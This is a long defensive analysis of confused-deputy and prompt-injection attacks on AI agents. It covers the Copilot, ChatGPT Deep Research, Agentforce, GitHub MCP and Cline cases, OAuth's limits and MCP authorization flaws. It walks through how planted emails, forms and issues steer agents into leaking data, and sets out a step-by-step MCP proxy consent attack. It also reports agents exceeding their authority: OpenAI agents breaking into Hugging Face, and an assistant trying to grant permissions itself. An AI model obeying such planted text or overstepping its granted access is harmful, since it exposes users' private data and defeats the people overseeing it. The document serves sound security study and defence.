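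Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement, and customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes some types of links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain situations. The second measure addresses the cause more directly but makes the product less useful, because Copilot may miss a customer's email that the employee needs.

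Gruss, of Aim Security, told Fortune (2025) that a long-term solution would require fundamentally redesigning how developers build agents. Aim sells protection for agents, so it had an interest in saying this, but two leaks published the following year support his view. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another way to get emails, meeting details and private files through Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time with one click on a link. The assistant again worked with the victim's permissions, so it could reach whatever the victim could, according to eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In August 2026 Varonis published another Copilot leak, CoSnitch, which used malicious links and tampered with the assistant's long-term memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft patched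 both.

ShadowLeak was a 2025 demonstration on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail. A crafted email again supplied the instructions, in text that the recipient couldn't see. The browser's list of approved addresses would not have stopped the attack, because the agent itself visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers. The user's browser and the employer's monitoring might therefore have recorded nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis* dates the report to June 2025 and the fix to early August, and mentions no campaign against real users.

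### Forms that anyone can fill in

Copilot Studio is a Microsoft product for building agents without writing code. A company might connect such an agent to its customer records and have it process web form submissions. The agent has the access its builder gave it, and its input comes from whoever fills in the form.

Capsule Security, the company that found CVE-2026-21520, showed that text submitted through a form could take over a Copilot Studio agent and make it send data out. CSO Online (2026) reported that this data could include personal details and customer records. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record, lists the attack as requiring no account and no help from a user. The agent's builder had authorised it to read the records, and the form was public by design, but nobody had built a check on whether a person filling in the form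 was allowed to direct how the agent used those records.

Microsoft classifies the flaw as command injection, an old category for programs that fail to neutralise special characters in their input. With a database query, a programmer can list the characters that turn data into a command and make them harmless. No such list exists for English, so although the category describes the fault well enough, the fix it implies isn't available.

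This was also a demonstration. The US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none" in the record on 24 January 2026, two days after Microsoft published it. Capsule didn't publish its account until April, so that entry doesn't show whether anyone tried the attack once the details were public.

Microsoft deployed a patch on 15 January, according to *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*. Claw Times (2026) also reports that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaking. It is safer to treat this claim as unconfirmed, because it is second-hand, it does not appear in Microsoft's record, and the article calls the patch four months old when it was three.

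An earlier case gives better evidence of how limited a fix can be. In 2025 the security company Zenity built a Copilot Studio agent, got it to leak its data without anyone clicking anything, and reported this to Microsoft, which rated the flaw critical and fixed it within two months. Zenity then tested the fix and reported, in an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, that the attack text no longer worked, apparently because a classifier now recognised it. Microsoft didn't disclose what it had changed, so this is Zenity's inference. If it's correct, the fix blocked only that wording, and the agent kept all its authority and still took instructions from the same strangers.

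Salesforce's Agentforce runs agents that can read a company's customer records. These agents also read enquiries that members of the public submit through a form on the company's website. In September 2025 Noma Security demonstrated that a submitted enquiry could make an agent send customer data to an outside address. Salesforce allowed data to go only to a list of trusted domains, but the registration of one domain on the list had expired. Noma bought it for a few dollars, and the list still allowed agents to send data there.

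The system did not check whether the trusted domain still belonged to the party that Salesforce had trusted. Salesforce recovered the domain and tightened its control of outgoing addresses. These measures blocked the route that Noma had found for sending data out, but did not change the form or the agent's access to the records.

In April 2026 Capsule reported another Agentforce leak that began with a public enquiry form. According to Claw Times, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default before an agent acts by email. That September Zenity published a third demonstration, SalesBleed. It used the form again but sent the data out through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, which bypassed the control on trusted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose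 Wider AI Agent Risk*. Salesforce had fixed that gap on 18 August.

Within about a year, researchers got customer data out of one product three times through a public form. Of these repairs, only human confirmation does more than block a particular route, because it gives someone a chance to notice that an action makes no sense. But it covers only email actions, and SalesBleed didn't use email.

### A public comment and a private project

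In the GitHub case of May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs connected an agent to GitHub through GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving agents tools. The agent held its user's access token, which covered both public and private projects. Unlike the cases above, this one involved no faulty filter or expired domain.

Anyone with a GitHub account can publicly report a problem with a public project by filing an issue. The researchers filed an issue containing instructions. Then, acting as the user, they asked the agent to look through the project's open issues. The agent read the issue, fetched information from the user's private projects and published it in the public project.

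GitHub's permission checks were correct each time, because the agent had the user's token and the user could read the private projects and write to the public one. No component checked for the combination of a stranger's instruction, a private read and then a public write. The researchers demonstrated the attack on accounts they had set up.

Invariant concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server, because the server's code had no bug. It recommended restricting an agent to one project per session and monitoring the flow of data between tools. The restriction would have prevented this attack, but developers often work across several projects at once, and helping with that is one of the reasons to give an agent access to GitHub.

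### Coding agents in build pipelines

A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test a software project and publish new versions of it. Some projects now run AI agents in their pipelines. A hijacked agent there can do more damage than a hijacked mail assistant, because the software a pipeline publishes runs on other people's computers.

Cline, an open-source coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort incoming issues. The agent could run commands on the project's build machines, and anyone who filed an issue could give it input because the issue's title went straight into the model's context. On 9 February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan published an account of how an outsider could exploit this to reach the credentials Cline used to publish releases. Cline had no barrier between the job that strangers could trigger and the jobs that handled those credentials.

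Eight days later, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline. It installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computer of anyone who installed the update. That version was downloaded about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline's maintainers withdrew it. The number of affected machines may be lower than the 4,000 often reported, because one machine can download a package twice and an automated system can download it without running it.

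The harm was real but fairly mild. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, though it has wide access to the computer it runs on, and the same release could have installed something much worse. The maintainers removed the issue-sorting agent, revoked the token and switched to short-lived publishing credentials.

The release was an ordinary use of a stolen token. If the thief took the route Khan had described, the confused deputy attack came earlier, when the sorting agent ran commands for a stranger, and led to the theft. Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use any that an agent leaks. Removing the agent meant it could no longer leak them. The concern isn't confined to one open-source project, since in July 2026 Novee Security published findings on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in similar pipelines.

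### How often does this happen?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This well-known incident doesn't count as a confused deputy attack, because no outside party was steering the agents and they went beyond their authority, whereas a confused deputy stays within its own.

Of the six main cases, two involved real harm (Instagram and Cline) and four were demonstrations. These cases don't establish what share of confused deputy attacks are harmless or whether criminals prefer the first form. Researchers choose their targets, and they tend to choose large commercial products whose makers will acknowledge a report. Many of these researchers work for companies that sell protection for agents. Nobody has published how many agents are exposed in these ways or how many attacks have been attempted against them,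 so we can't calculate how often such attacks occur or succeed.

The two forms also differ in how easily anyone notices them. A person who loses an Instagram account finds out on trying to log in, and a defaced White House account makes the news, but Meta still took about six weeks to discover the attacks. A leak through a mail assistant locks nobody out. In the EchoLeak demonstration, the email also told Copilot not to mention it, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Victims of a successful attack like this might never learn of it, so the lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there were none. That evidence is stronger for hosted products, where the vendor can search its own records, though outsiders have to rely on the vendor's account of the result.

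Demonstrations are good evidence of whether an attack works against a product as sold. A single email got past several separate defences at Microsoft, which had strong reasons to make them work. The repeated leaks in Copilot and Agentforce also show that closing one route left others open. These demonstrations don't show how many criminals were looking for those routes.

The attackers who targeted Instagram needed the least skill of any in these cases and did the most damage that has been counted. Comparing two email addresses would have stopped them. Companies have good reason to start with checks like this, which are easy to add and don't depend on the model, before tackling the harder problem of what their agents read.

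## What does OAuth assume, and which of those assumptions do agents break?

The Instagram attackers succeeded because a check was missing. Agents that connect to someone's mail, files or bank account usually have to pass well-tested checks in OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without revealing the password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the standards body OpenID Foundation, describes OAuth's consent flow as the main way consumer agents obtain a user's authority.

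### Connecting an assistant to a mailbox

Suppose an employee wants to connect an assistant to a work mailbox. In OAuth's terms, the assistant is the client and the mail service is the resource server. An authorization server logs people in and issues access tokens. Within the assistant, the harness does the client's work, since it holds the token and the model only writes tool calls.

1. The client sends the employee's browser to the authorization server. The request contains the client's identifier, the address to return to, the scopes the client wants and a scrambled copy of a fresh secret.
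2. The authorization server logs the employee in and shows a consent screen, which might read "This app wants to read your mail and send mail as you".
3. If the employee agrees, the server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code.
4. The client sends the code and the original secret directly to the authorization server. The server checks the secret against the scrambled copy, so a thief who intercepted the code can't use it.
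5. The server returns an access token, and often a refresh token that the client can exchange for new access tokens without asking the employee again.
6. The client attaches the access token to every request it makes to the mail service.

The token shows the mail service who issued it, which user it concerns, which service should accept it, when it expires and which scopes it carries, but not what the employee wanted done. A token for summarising mail and a token for answering customers look the same if they carry the same scopes. Inckot's *Who's Driving?*, a slide deck from a company that sells a security gateway for agents, also notes that even a properly scoped token does not encode why the user granted it.

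This omission does little harm as long as the client behaves predictably, the user understands what they are agreeing to, the scopes reflect the risks, and the results go back to the person who consented.

### The client does what its publisher coded

People can infer a good deal about what ordinary software will do from its client identifier. A calendar app with permission to send mail uses it to send invitations because its publisher programmed it to. An agent's publisher wrote the harness, but how the agent uses a token depends on what the model reads. South contrasts ordinary clients, which act on button clicks and forms, with agents, which have to work out from email threads and scanned invoices how much authority the user meant to give.

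This can go wrong without an attacker. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes testing an assistant meant to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant tried to change the permissions itself instead of filing a request.

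The authorization server can't detect when an agent departs from the user's instruction, because it never sees the instruction. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to list the search services on a cloud account. The agent requests the scope for that task and another for listing the company's subscriptions. If an administrator has put both scopes on the agent's permitted list, the server grants both.

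### The user can foresee what the client will do

The consent screen appears once, before the work begins. One of Inckot's slides describes a user who approves reading email. The agent then passes the mail to a code interpreter that calls an outside service. South imagines a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget to get more clicks. The agent may then make hundreds of calls in a few seconds, pausing campaigns, adjusting bids and moving money. Another agent might spend weeks setting up accounts and equipment for a new employee. No consent screen could list these actions in advance, because the agent hasn't chosen them yet.

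Developers tend to deal with this by asking for broad access at the start. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a finding by Dimova and colleagues that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request scopes they don't need. That figure covers websites in general, so the habit isn't unique to agents, but an agent can do more with the extra access.

Asking for approval too often causes consent fatigue, in which people begin to approve prompts without reading them. South expects that one person could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. People who face that many prompts are less protected than one would expect from being asked so often, and the log still records that they agreed to everything.

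### A scope describes the risk well enough

The internet standard *RFC 9396* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) accepts that scopes are good enough for coarse requests such as reading someone's profile, but says they cannot express a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains this by dividing an operation into an operator, such as "transfer", and its operands, such as the amount and the recipient. A scope covers only the operator, so a user who wants to send Bob $100 has to let the agent make transfers of any size to anyone, or give up on the task.

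An OAuth scope for sending mail doesn't restrict the recipient or the contents, where almost all of the danger lies. Tymshare's staff had the same problem with a licence that covered a whole directory when the compiler needed only one file.

Scopes also do little to limit what an agent can do by combining one kind of access with another. Permission to read mail doesn't allow the client to send anything, but an agent that can also open web pages can leak the mail by putting it in a web address, as happened in ShadowLeak. Opening web pages often requires no permission from the mail service or anyone else.

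Sharma and colleagues object to fixing this with finer scopes, such as one for transfers up to $500, because the number of scopes multiplies with every operand and some values don't exist when the user consents. If the task is to move a quarter of a bank balance, nobody knows the amount until the agent has looked up the balance.

### Results go back to the user who consented

Okta, which sells identity software, argues that OAuth worked for two decades because applications returned data to the user who had authorised the access. This slightly oversimplifies the history, because apps have long used OAuth to post on people's social media accounts, though they usually posted what the user had written or chosen. An agent in a shared workspace chooses what to fetch and then shows it to everyone present.

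South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The officer may see salary data, but some people in the channel may not. If the agent retrieves salaries with the officer's permission and includes them in an answer, those people read them even though every check on the retrieval was correct. This is the first form of the confused deputy again, where the person with fewer rights than the agent is a colleague in the channel.

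Okta proposes that the system work out in advance what every member of the channel is allowed to see and give the agent credentials for only that. This seems right for a channel with a known list of members, though South warns that it becomes complicated in any real implementation. It helps less with email, because the employee is the only audience when the assistant fetches the messages, and the model picks an outside recipient later.

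### Every check passes

Suppose the employee asks this assistant to summarize the morning's mail, and a stranger's email gets it to forward a confidential draft agreement to an outside address. The token has scopes for reading and sending mail, and OAuth's checks give the following results.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the client registered, with the right return address? | Yes, the company approved this assistant |
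| Did the user agree to these scopes? | Yes, on the consent screen |
| Is the token genuine and still valid? | Yes, the server issued it 20 minutes ago |
| Is the token meant for this service? | Yes, it names the mail service |
| Does the scope cover the operation? | Yes, it includes sending |
| May this user send from this mailbox? | Yes, it is the employee's own |

All six answers are correct, but the recipient's address came from the stranger, and none of the checks covers that. Making the six checks stricter wouldn't help, because neither the token nor the request has a field for where the address came from.

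Inckot describes nearly the same sequence, with one token used first to read and then to send. His company's remedy, labelled the "Confused-Deputy Kill Switch" on a slide, allows a call only if the agent's policy and the user's policy both permit it. It would have protected the customer records from Sarah, who was using Priya's credentials through an agent. The remedy doesn't stop the agreement from being forwarded, because both the employee and the assistant are allowed to send mail. Preventing that would mean forbidding the assistant to send mail, which would also stop it from answering customers.

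### Rich Authorization Requests

RFC 9396 lets a client describe the access it wants in a structured object instead of a one-word scope. The document's main example specifies a payment of €123.50 to Merchant A, with the merchant's account number. The authorization server shows these details to the user and attaches them to the token, and the payment service can then refuse any payment with a different amount or recipient. A company could define a similar object for mail that lists the permitted recipients. If the employee had authorised messages to only two named customers, the mail service would have refused to send to the stranger's address.

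The standard defines a general format and leaves most of the details to whoever runs each service, who must define the types of object, decide how the consent screen displays them and write the code that enforces them. Lodderstedt and colleagues say that no standard method exists for deciding whether one request asks for more than another. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, adds that the standard gives clients no way to look up what a type requires. His draft proposes a way to do so, along with an error message for requests that lack enough detail. An agent that connects to many unfamiliar services would need something like this.

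Because the client writes the request, an assistant already misled by the stranger's email may ask for permission to write to the stranger. RFC 9396 tells clients to protect requests against tampering where this is a concern, for instance by signing them, but a signature doesn't help when the client itself asks for the wrong thing. The employee might notice the unfamiliar address on the consent screen.

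The standard handles this better when a client asks for access to a medical record without saying which, and the user picks the record on the authorization server's own page. The server then adds the record's identifier to the token. The person entitled to grant access supplies the reference and the permission together, much as Tymshare's customer would have done by handing the compiler a capability for the output file. An employee could choose mail recipients the same way, on a page that the model can't write to. This would suit an occasional sensitive message but would be tiresome for routine correspondence.

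### Key-bound tokens and short lifetimes

*RFC 9449* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) defines DPoP, which ties a token to a secret key held by the client. With each request, the client sends a fresh proof signed with the key, and the service rejects a token that arrives without one. A thief who copies only the token can't use it. But the employee's assistant has both the token and the key, so the harness signs the request to forward the agreement as it signs any other.

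Short token lifetimes also mainly limit how long a thief can use a stolen token. The sample token in RFC 9396 lasts for an hour, while an agent can read a hostile email and act on it in seconds. When a long task outlasts the token, the client uses its refresh token to get another. South considers expiry by time a poor fit for fast-moving agents and suggests limiting the number of operations instead. That would contain an agent that was deleting thousands of files, but an assistant allowed to send even one message could still forward a confidential agreement.

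### Asking the user again

Step-up consent means asking for further approval when the client wants to do something risky. One OpenID standard for this, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), lets an agent ask the authorization server to contact the user on another device, such as a phone. The agent can do other work while it waits. South recommends this for sensitive actions that come up hours or days after the original instruction.

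*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, objects that the OpenID Foundation's proposals rely on CIBA for human consent and that this cannot keep up with how fast autonomous agents act. The objection is fair if every call needs approval, but South also says that approving every action is impossible and suggests prompting only for unusual requests. Some component then has to decide what counts as unusual. Many employees send documents to outside addresses every day, so the stranger's request might go through as routine.

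The approval screen also protects the user only if it describes the action accurately. CIBA lets the agent supply the message describing the action, and a hijacked agent may supply a misleading one. Vuppala's article in Biometric Update gives two sensible conditions. For higher-risk actions, confirming should require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey, and the record should state what the person saw and authorize only that.

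### Matching scopes to the task

An assistant that only has to summarise mail doesn't need permission to send it. If its token had lacked the scope for sending, the mail service would have rejected the request to forward the agreement. Several groups have therefore tried giving an agent a fresh, narrow token for each task.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested how well correctly limited permissions prevent harmful actions. Five small language models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, with hostile instructions planted in the content they retrieved. He recorded each request a model produced and submitted the same request under different credentials. With a broad token, the service carried out a harmful request in 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions, depending on the model. With a token limited to the actions and resources that the task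 required, it carried out no harmful requests and refused no permitted ones. Adding DPoP to the narrow token showed no further benefit against harmful actions.

The zero follows from how the experiment defines harm. Hagverdiyev counts a request as harmful only if it falls outside the task's permissions, and a working narrow token blocks all such requests. A harmful request within the permissions would not have counted. The useful findings are how often small models go outside their task and that the restriction blocked no legitimate requests. Hagverdiyev also wrote the permissions by hand, which would be impractical for every instruction an office worker types.

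El Helou and colleagues at Cisco tested whether a language model can choose an agent's permissions. In their design, a trusted program captures the user's instruction before the agent receives it and sends a copy to the authorization server. When the agent requests access, a second model at the server compares each requested tool with that instruction, and the server issues a token for the tools that match. A stranger's email can't change the instruction that the second model receives, which is an advantage over having the agent judge its own requests.

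To test the matching, they collected 352 tools from 12 public servers and had GPT-4o write tasks that needed one, two or three of them. They then mixed the correct tool requests with incorrect ones. These are the results on their test set:

| Tools needed | Correct decisions | Needed tools approved | Approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% | 81% |

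The matcher judges each tool separately, so its errors add up over a task. If it approves each of three needed tools with probability 0.57, and its decisions are independent, it approves all three with probability 0.57³, or about 0.19, and fails to do so with probability 0.81. El Helou and colleagues report a similar cumulative false-negative rate of 0.78 for such tasks. Most of the three-tool tasks would have stalled for lack of access. Users who are refused repeatedly will press for broader permissions, and the company may return to the broad permissions it started with.

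The matcher did better on a second dataset, approving 86% of the needed tools in three-tool tasks. The instructions there were more explicit, often listing actions that each pointed to one tool. GPT-4o also did the matching, and a newer model might well make fewer mistakes. However, the incorrect requests were sampled at random, while an attacker would choose a tool that seemed to suit the task.

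*CAPMAS* (2026) trained a small text model for the same job and reports that it picked exactly the right set of permissions about 91% of the time. It took 17 milliseconds, which matters because the user is waiting during the check. The paper used El Helou and colleagues' dataset along with another, but scored whole sets of permissions after training on matched pairs of instructions and tool descriptions, so the two results aren't directly comparable. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) instead trains the main agent to choose narrow permissions for its helpers. In its satellite-mapping example, the trained agent gave each helper access to fewer files and tools and still completed the task. This is only one example, and the main agent might itself have read something hostile before assigning permissions.

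Even perfect matching only determines which scopes to grant. If the employee asks the assistant to answer the morning's customer emails, the matcher should approve the scope for sending email. The assistant can then use the token to email the stranger as well as the customers.

### Are the existing standards enough?

South argues that current OAuth practice robustly secures an agent that uses several tools within one trust domain, a set of systems where one authority, such as a company's login service, controls access. The company's administrators can set narrow scopes centrally and withdraw them. South expects trouble when agents work across organisations, run for long periods without the user or serve several people at once. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) likewise builds on OAuth, proposing to extend it and its identity layer, OpenID Connect, to agents.

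This is a reasonable account of how to connect systems securely, but a confused deputy attack depends on who wrote the text an agent reads, and a trust domain is defined only by who runs the servers. In the example, the employee's company owns the mail server, login service and mailbox, but the mailbox is full of messages from outside the trust domain. EchoLeak worked against an assistant that was using an employee's own access to company data.

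Vuppala makes a better case for existing standards in Biometric Update, using a hypothetical employee named Emily who wants to view a usage dashboard before a customer review. The assistant finds the dashboard and shows her what it will submit. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one action she has permitted, submitting a request for viewing access. The request system accepts that action once. If the assistant tries to grant the access itself, as the one in his test did, the application refuses, because a separate service holds that permission and acts only after an approver signs off. He says this can be built with Rich Authorization Requests and token exchange, which lets an agent act for Emily under its own name, but that the company still has to decide what Emily may delegate because neither standard determines it.

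That record describes the task, so using the existing standards fully already means including the task in the authorization. People who want new standards think this should be the general rule and that services should be able to check calls whose details nobody knew at the start. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), still a draft, proposes binding tokens to specific tasks and declared purposes. But a declared purpose doesn't restrict a token by itself. If a token is marked "summarise mail", the mail service still needs a rule that summarising doesn't include sending, and a read-only scope would already have blocked sending.

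Sharma and colleagues go further by having each service work out which calls to expect. The user's instruction goes to every service involved, where a language model translates it once into a formula. If the task is to pay Citi a quarter of the user's Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase expects a payment to Citi of that balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about one of $101. Sharma and colleagues distinguish this from a company rule that caps payments at $500, which doesn't authorize an agent to pay $499 when the user said $100.

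On the paper's own benchmark, the system allowed all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. The paper assumes that the instruction is unambiguous, that users review each one carefully, and that every service runs a language model it can trust to translate correctly. It argues that translation mistakes will mostly cause unnecessary questions to the user, because the system refuses anything it doesn't expect. Every service would need to adopt the scheme, and each would receive the user's whole instruction, including parts that concern other companies.

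For now, an organisation can do much with existing standards when someone can name the resource and the action before the agent starts, as with Emily's dashboard. A payment that depends on a balance needs something like Sharma and colleagues' formula. Correspondence is harder for both approaches. If the employee tells the assistant to answer everyone who wrote this morning, that includes the stranger, so replying to him is part of the task. Whether the reply does harm then depends on what the assistant puts in it.

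## How do confused deputies arise in the Model Context Protocol?

Many agents obtain and use OAuth tokens through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the tool standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An agent's harness contains an MCP client, which connects to MCP servers on the user's own machine or elsewhere. Each server offers tools for tasks such as searching documents or creating a calendar event. A server often holds credentials for another service because it turns the agent's tool calls into requests to that service. This makes the server a second deputy, which can become confused even when the agent behaves perfectly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, but this is the company's own figure and doesn't measure how many servers are in use.

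### An attack that involves no language model

Suppose a remote MCP server lets agents work with a document service. The server is registered with the document service as a single client, so all agents that connect through it share one fixed identifier. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the maintainers' guidance for developers, calls this kind of server a proxy server. Suppose also that MCP clients can register themselves with the proxy by sending a name and a return address, where the proxy will send authorization codes. An attacker can then take over an employee's access as follows.

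1. The employee connects a legitimate client to the proxy. The proxy sends the employee's browser to the document service, which asks whether the proxy may have access, and the employee agrees.
2. The document service stores a cookie in the browser to record that this person has approved the proxy's identifier.
3. The attacker registers his own client with the proxy, giving a return address on his own server.
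4. He sends the employee a link that starts an authorization request for his client.
5. The employee clicks the link. The proxy sends the browser to the document service under the same identifier as before, and the document service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
6. The document service sends a code to the proxy, which exchanges it for a token to the employee's documents. The proxy then issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's return address.
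7. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for a token to the proxy, through which he can now reach the employee's documents.

The attack works even if the employee's agent is switched off. Training a model to ignore hostile instructions would not prevent it, because the attack uses only a browser, a link and two servers that work as designed.

The employee approved the proxy, and the document service recognised it correctly. But the employee meant to approve access through one client, and the cookie records only the identifier that every client shares. Close's objection to access control lists applies here, since the document service has to grant or refuse access without information about which client the proxy is acting for. The one-time secret that protects OAuth codes from thieves doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker's client started the request and so the attacker chose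 the secret.

### Asking for consent for each client

The attack needs a fixed identifier, clients that register themselves, an outside service that remembers consent, and a proxy that doesn't ask for consent itself. The proxy's operator can most easily change the last condition. Before sending the browser to the document service, the proxy should check whether this user has approved this particular client. If not, it should show a page with the client's name, the access it wants and the return address. The employee who clicked the attacker's link would then see a request from an unfamiliar client before the browser went any further.

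The consent page is easy to implement incorrectly. A proxy that stores only that the user has consented has the same flaw as the document service, so the Model Context Protocol guidance requires it to store the client's identifier as well. The proxy must also stop other sites from displaying the page in a frame, which would allow clickjacking. It must wait until the user has approved before setting the cookie that lets a request continue, or an attacker could construct a request that skips the page.

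The consent page still protects users only if they read it. An attacker can register a client under a familiar name, so the return address is the best clue to who is behind the request, and many people won't know what address to expect.

A proxy can also misdirect a code after the user has consented. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a database management server that put the return address into a value sent through the user's browser and didn't check whether anyone had changed it on the way. An attacker could substitute his own address, wait for the user to log in at the outside service, and have the server forward the code to him. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the address on the server and sending the browser only a meaningless reference to it.

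### Why a server must not pass tokens along

A proxy's developer who doesn't want to manage a second set of credentials might have the server forward whatever token the client sends to the outside service. This is called token passthrough. It looks harmless because users are only reaching their own data.

The server may accept a token issued for another service. Suppose the employee also uses a weather tool, and the tool's operator keeps the token that the employee's client sends. If the document proxy accepts that token without checking which service it was issued for, the operator can use it to make the proxy retrieve the employee's documents with the proxy's own access, even though the operator has no access to them.

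Forwarding also means that the token may go unchecked, because the proxy and the document service each rely on the other to check it. The document service's logs may attribute the requests to the wrong party, and a thief with a stolen token can use the proxy as a relay. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, a server that only forwards requests today may need its own security controls later, and these are easier to add if it has had separate tokens from the start.

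RFC 8707, an OAuth standard for "resource indicators", ties a token to one server. The client includes the MCP server's web address in its authorization request and again when it exchanges the code for a token. The authorization server records that address in the token as the audience, meaning the service that should accept the token. The weather tool's token would name the weather tool, so the document proxy would reject it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires clients to send the address even to authorization servers that don't support the standard. Those servers might not bind the token to the address, so the MCP server needs another way to verify that the token was meant for it.

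An MCP server that calls an outside service must get a separate token from that service's authorization server. Glama's *ADR-005* reproduces a design record from a project that connects agents to Nextcloud, a file-storage service. The project's server had been forwarding its clients' tokens to Nextcloud. Its developers planned an optional mode that exchanges each token for a separate Nextcloud token, and a default mode that uses tokens naming both the server and Nextcloud as audiences. Tokens in the default mode pass both audience checks, but forwarding one still breaks the rule on separate tokens, and anyone who steals it from the server can use it directly at Nextcloud.

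Audience checks don't stop the proxy attack, because the attacker's client requests a token for the proxy and receives one that correctly names the proxy as its audience.

### How the rules changed

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 adopted; self-registration recommended; no rule on a token's audience |
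| June 2025 | Audience checks required; passthrough forbidden; consent for each self-registered client required of proxies with a fixed identifier |
| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves by a web address; servers can ask for more scopes as needed |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server answered, if the answer names one; self-registration deprecated |

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended self-registration and described how a server could act as a client of an outside service, which are two of the conditions for the attack. It included instructions for developers to validate return addresses and consider the security implications of "token chaining", but did not require consent for each client. The June revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) added that requirement 12 weeks later, along with the rules on audiences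 and passthrough.

The July 2026 revision addresses a different problem, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) calls a mix-up attack. A client connects to several authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them tries to get the client to send him a code that an honest server issued. Clients must now record which authorization server they expect a response from and compare it with the name in the response. The protection is incomplete because authorization servers are only encouraged to include their names, and a client may accept a response without a name if the server has never advertised that it includes one. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later revision.

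The same revision removed sessions from the protocol, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that keeps data between calls, such as a shopping cart, now gives the client a reference to it, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. If the server opens any cart whose reference it receives, one user can send another user's reference and change that user's cart. Quarkslab's medical chatbot has the same fault with patient numbers. Under the guidance, developers should link each reference to the logged-in user and reject it from anyone else.

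Authorization has remained optional in every revision of the protocol since March 2025, although Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory from that date. Under the specification, remote servers "SHOULD" follow the authorization rules, and the strict requirements apply only to those that do. Local servers that communicate directly with a program on the same machine take their credentials from that machine's settings instead. Such a server may use the same key for every call it receives, which is ambient authority much like the Tymshare compiler's.

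### How a server identifies a client

Self-registration became popular because a client's developers can't know in advance which servers its users will want, and registering every client by hand with every authorization server would be impractical. But because anyone can register a name, the name is little evidence of who is behind the client.

The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) now recommends registering clients in advance if the client and server already know each other, and using a "Client ID Metadata Document" if they don't. With the second method, the client's identifier is the web address of a short document on its publisher's site, which lists the client's name and permitted return addresses. The authorization server fetches the document and refuses any return address that isn't listed, and an attacker can't add his own because the document is on someone else's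 site.

The attacker can still publish a document on his own site. A server open to all clients would accept it, so a proxy that sent the browser straight to the document service would probably remain vulnerable to the remembered consent. The benefit is that a consent page can show a domain the attacker really controls instead of a name he made up. Desktop programs are harder to identify because their return addresses usually point to the user's own machine, where another program could claim to be the familiar client and collect the code. Authorization servers therefore must display the return address's host name and should warn the user when it is local.

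Fetching the document can also turn the authorization server into a confused deputy, because a stranger supplies the address and the server may be able to reach private administration pages that the stranger can't. This fits Karp's definition exactly. The guidance recommends blocking requests to private addresses.

Self-registration will stay in the specification for some time because the maintainers' policy requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. Proxies that support it remain vulnerable to the original attack if they don't ask for consent.

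### Letting the employer decide

Companies can avoid individual consent screens through an optional Model Context Protocol extension, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*. An administrator instead approves certain clients and servers through the identity provider, the service employees use to log in to their work accounts. When an employee's client needs to reach a server, it requests a short-lived signed statement from the identity provider that this user may access the server through this client. The client then exchanges the statement for an ordinary access token at the server's own authorization server.

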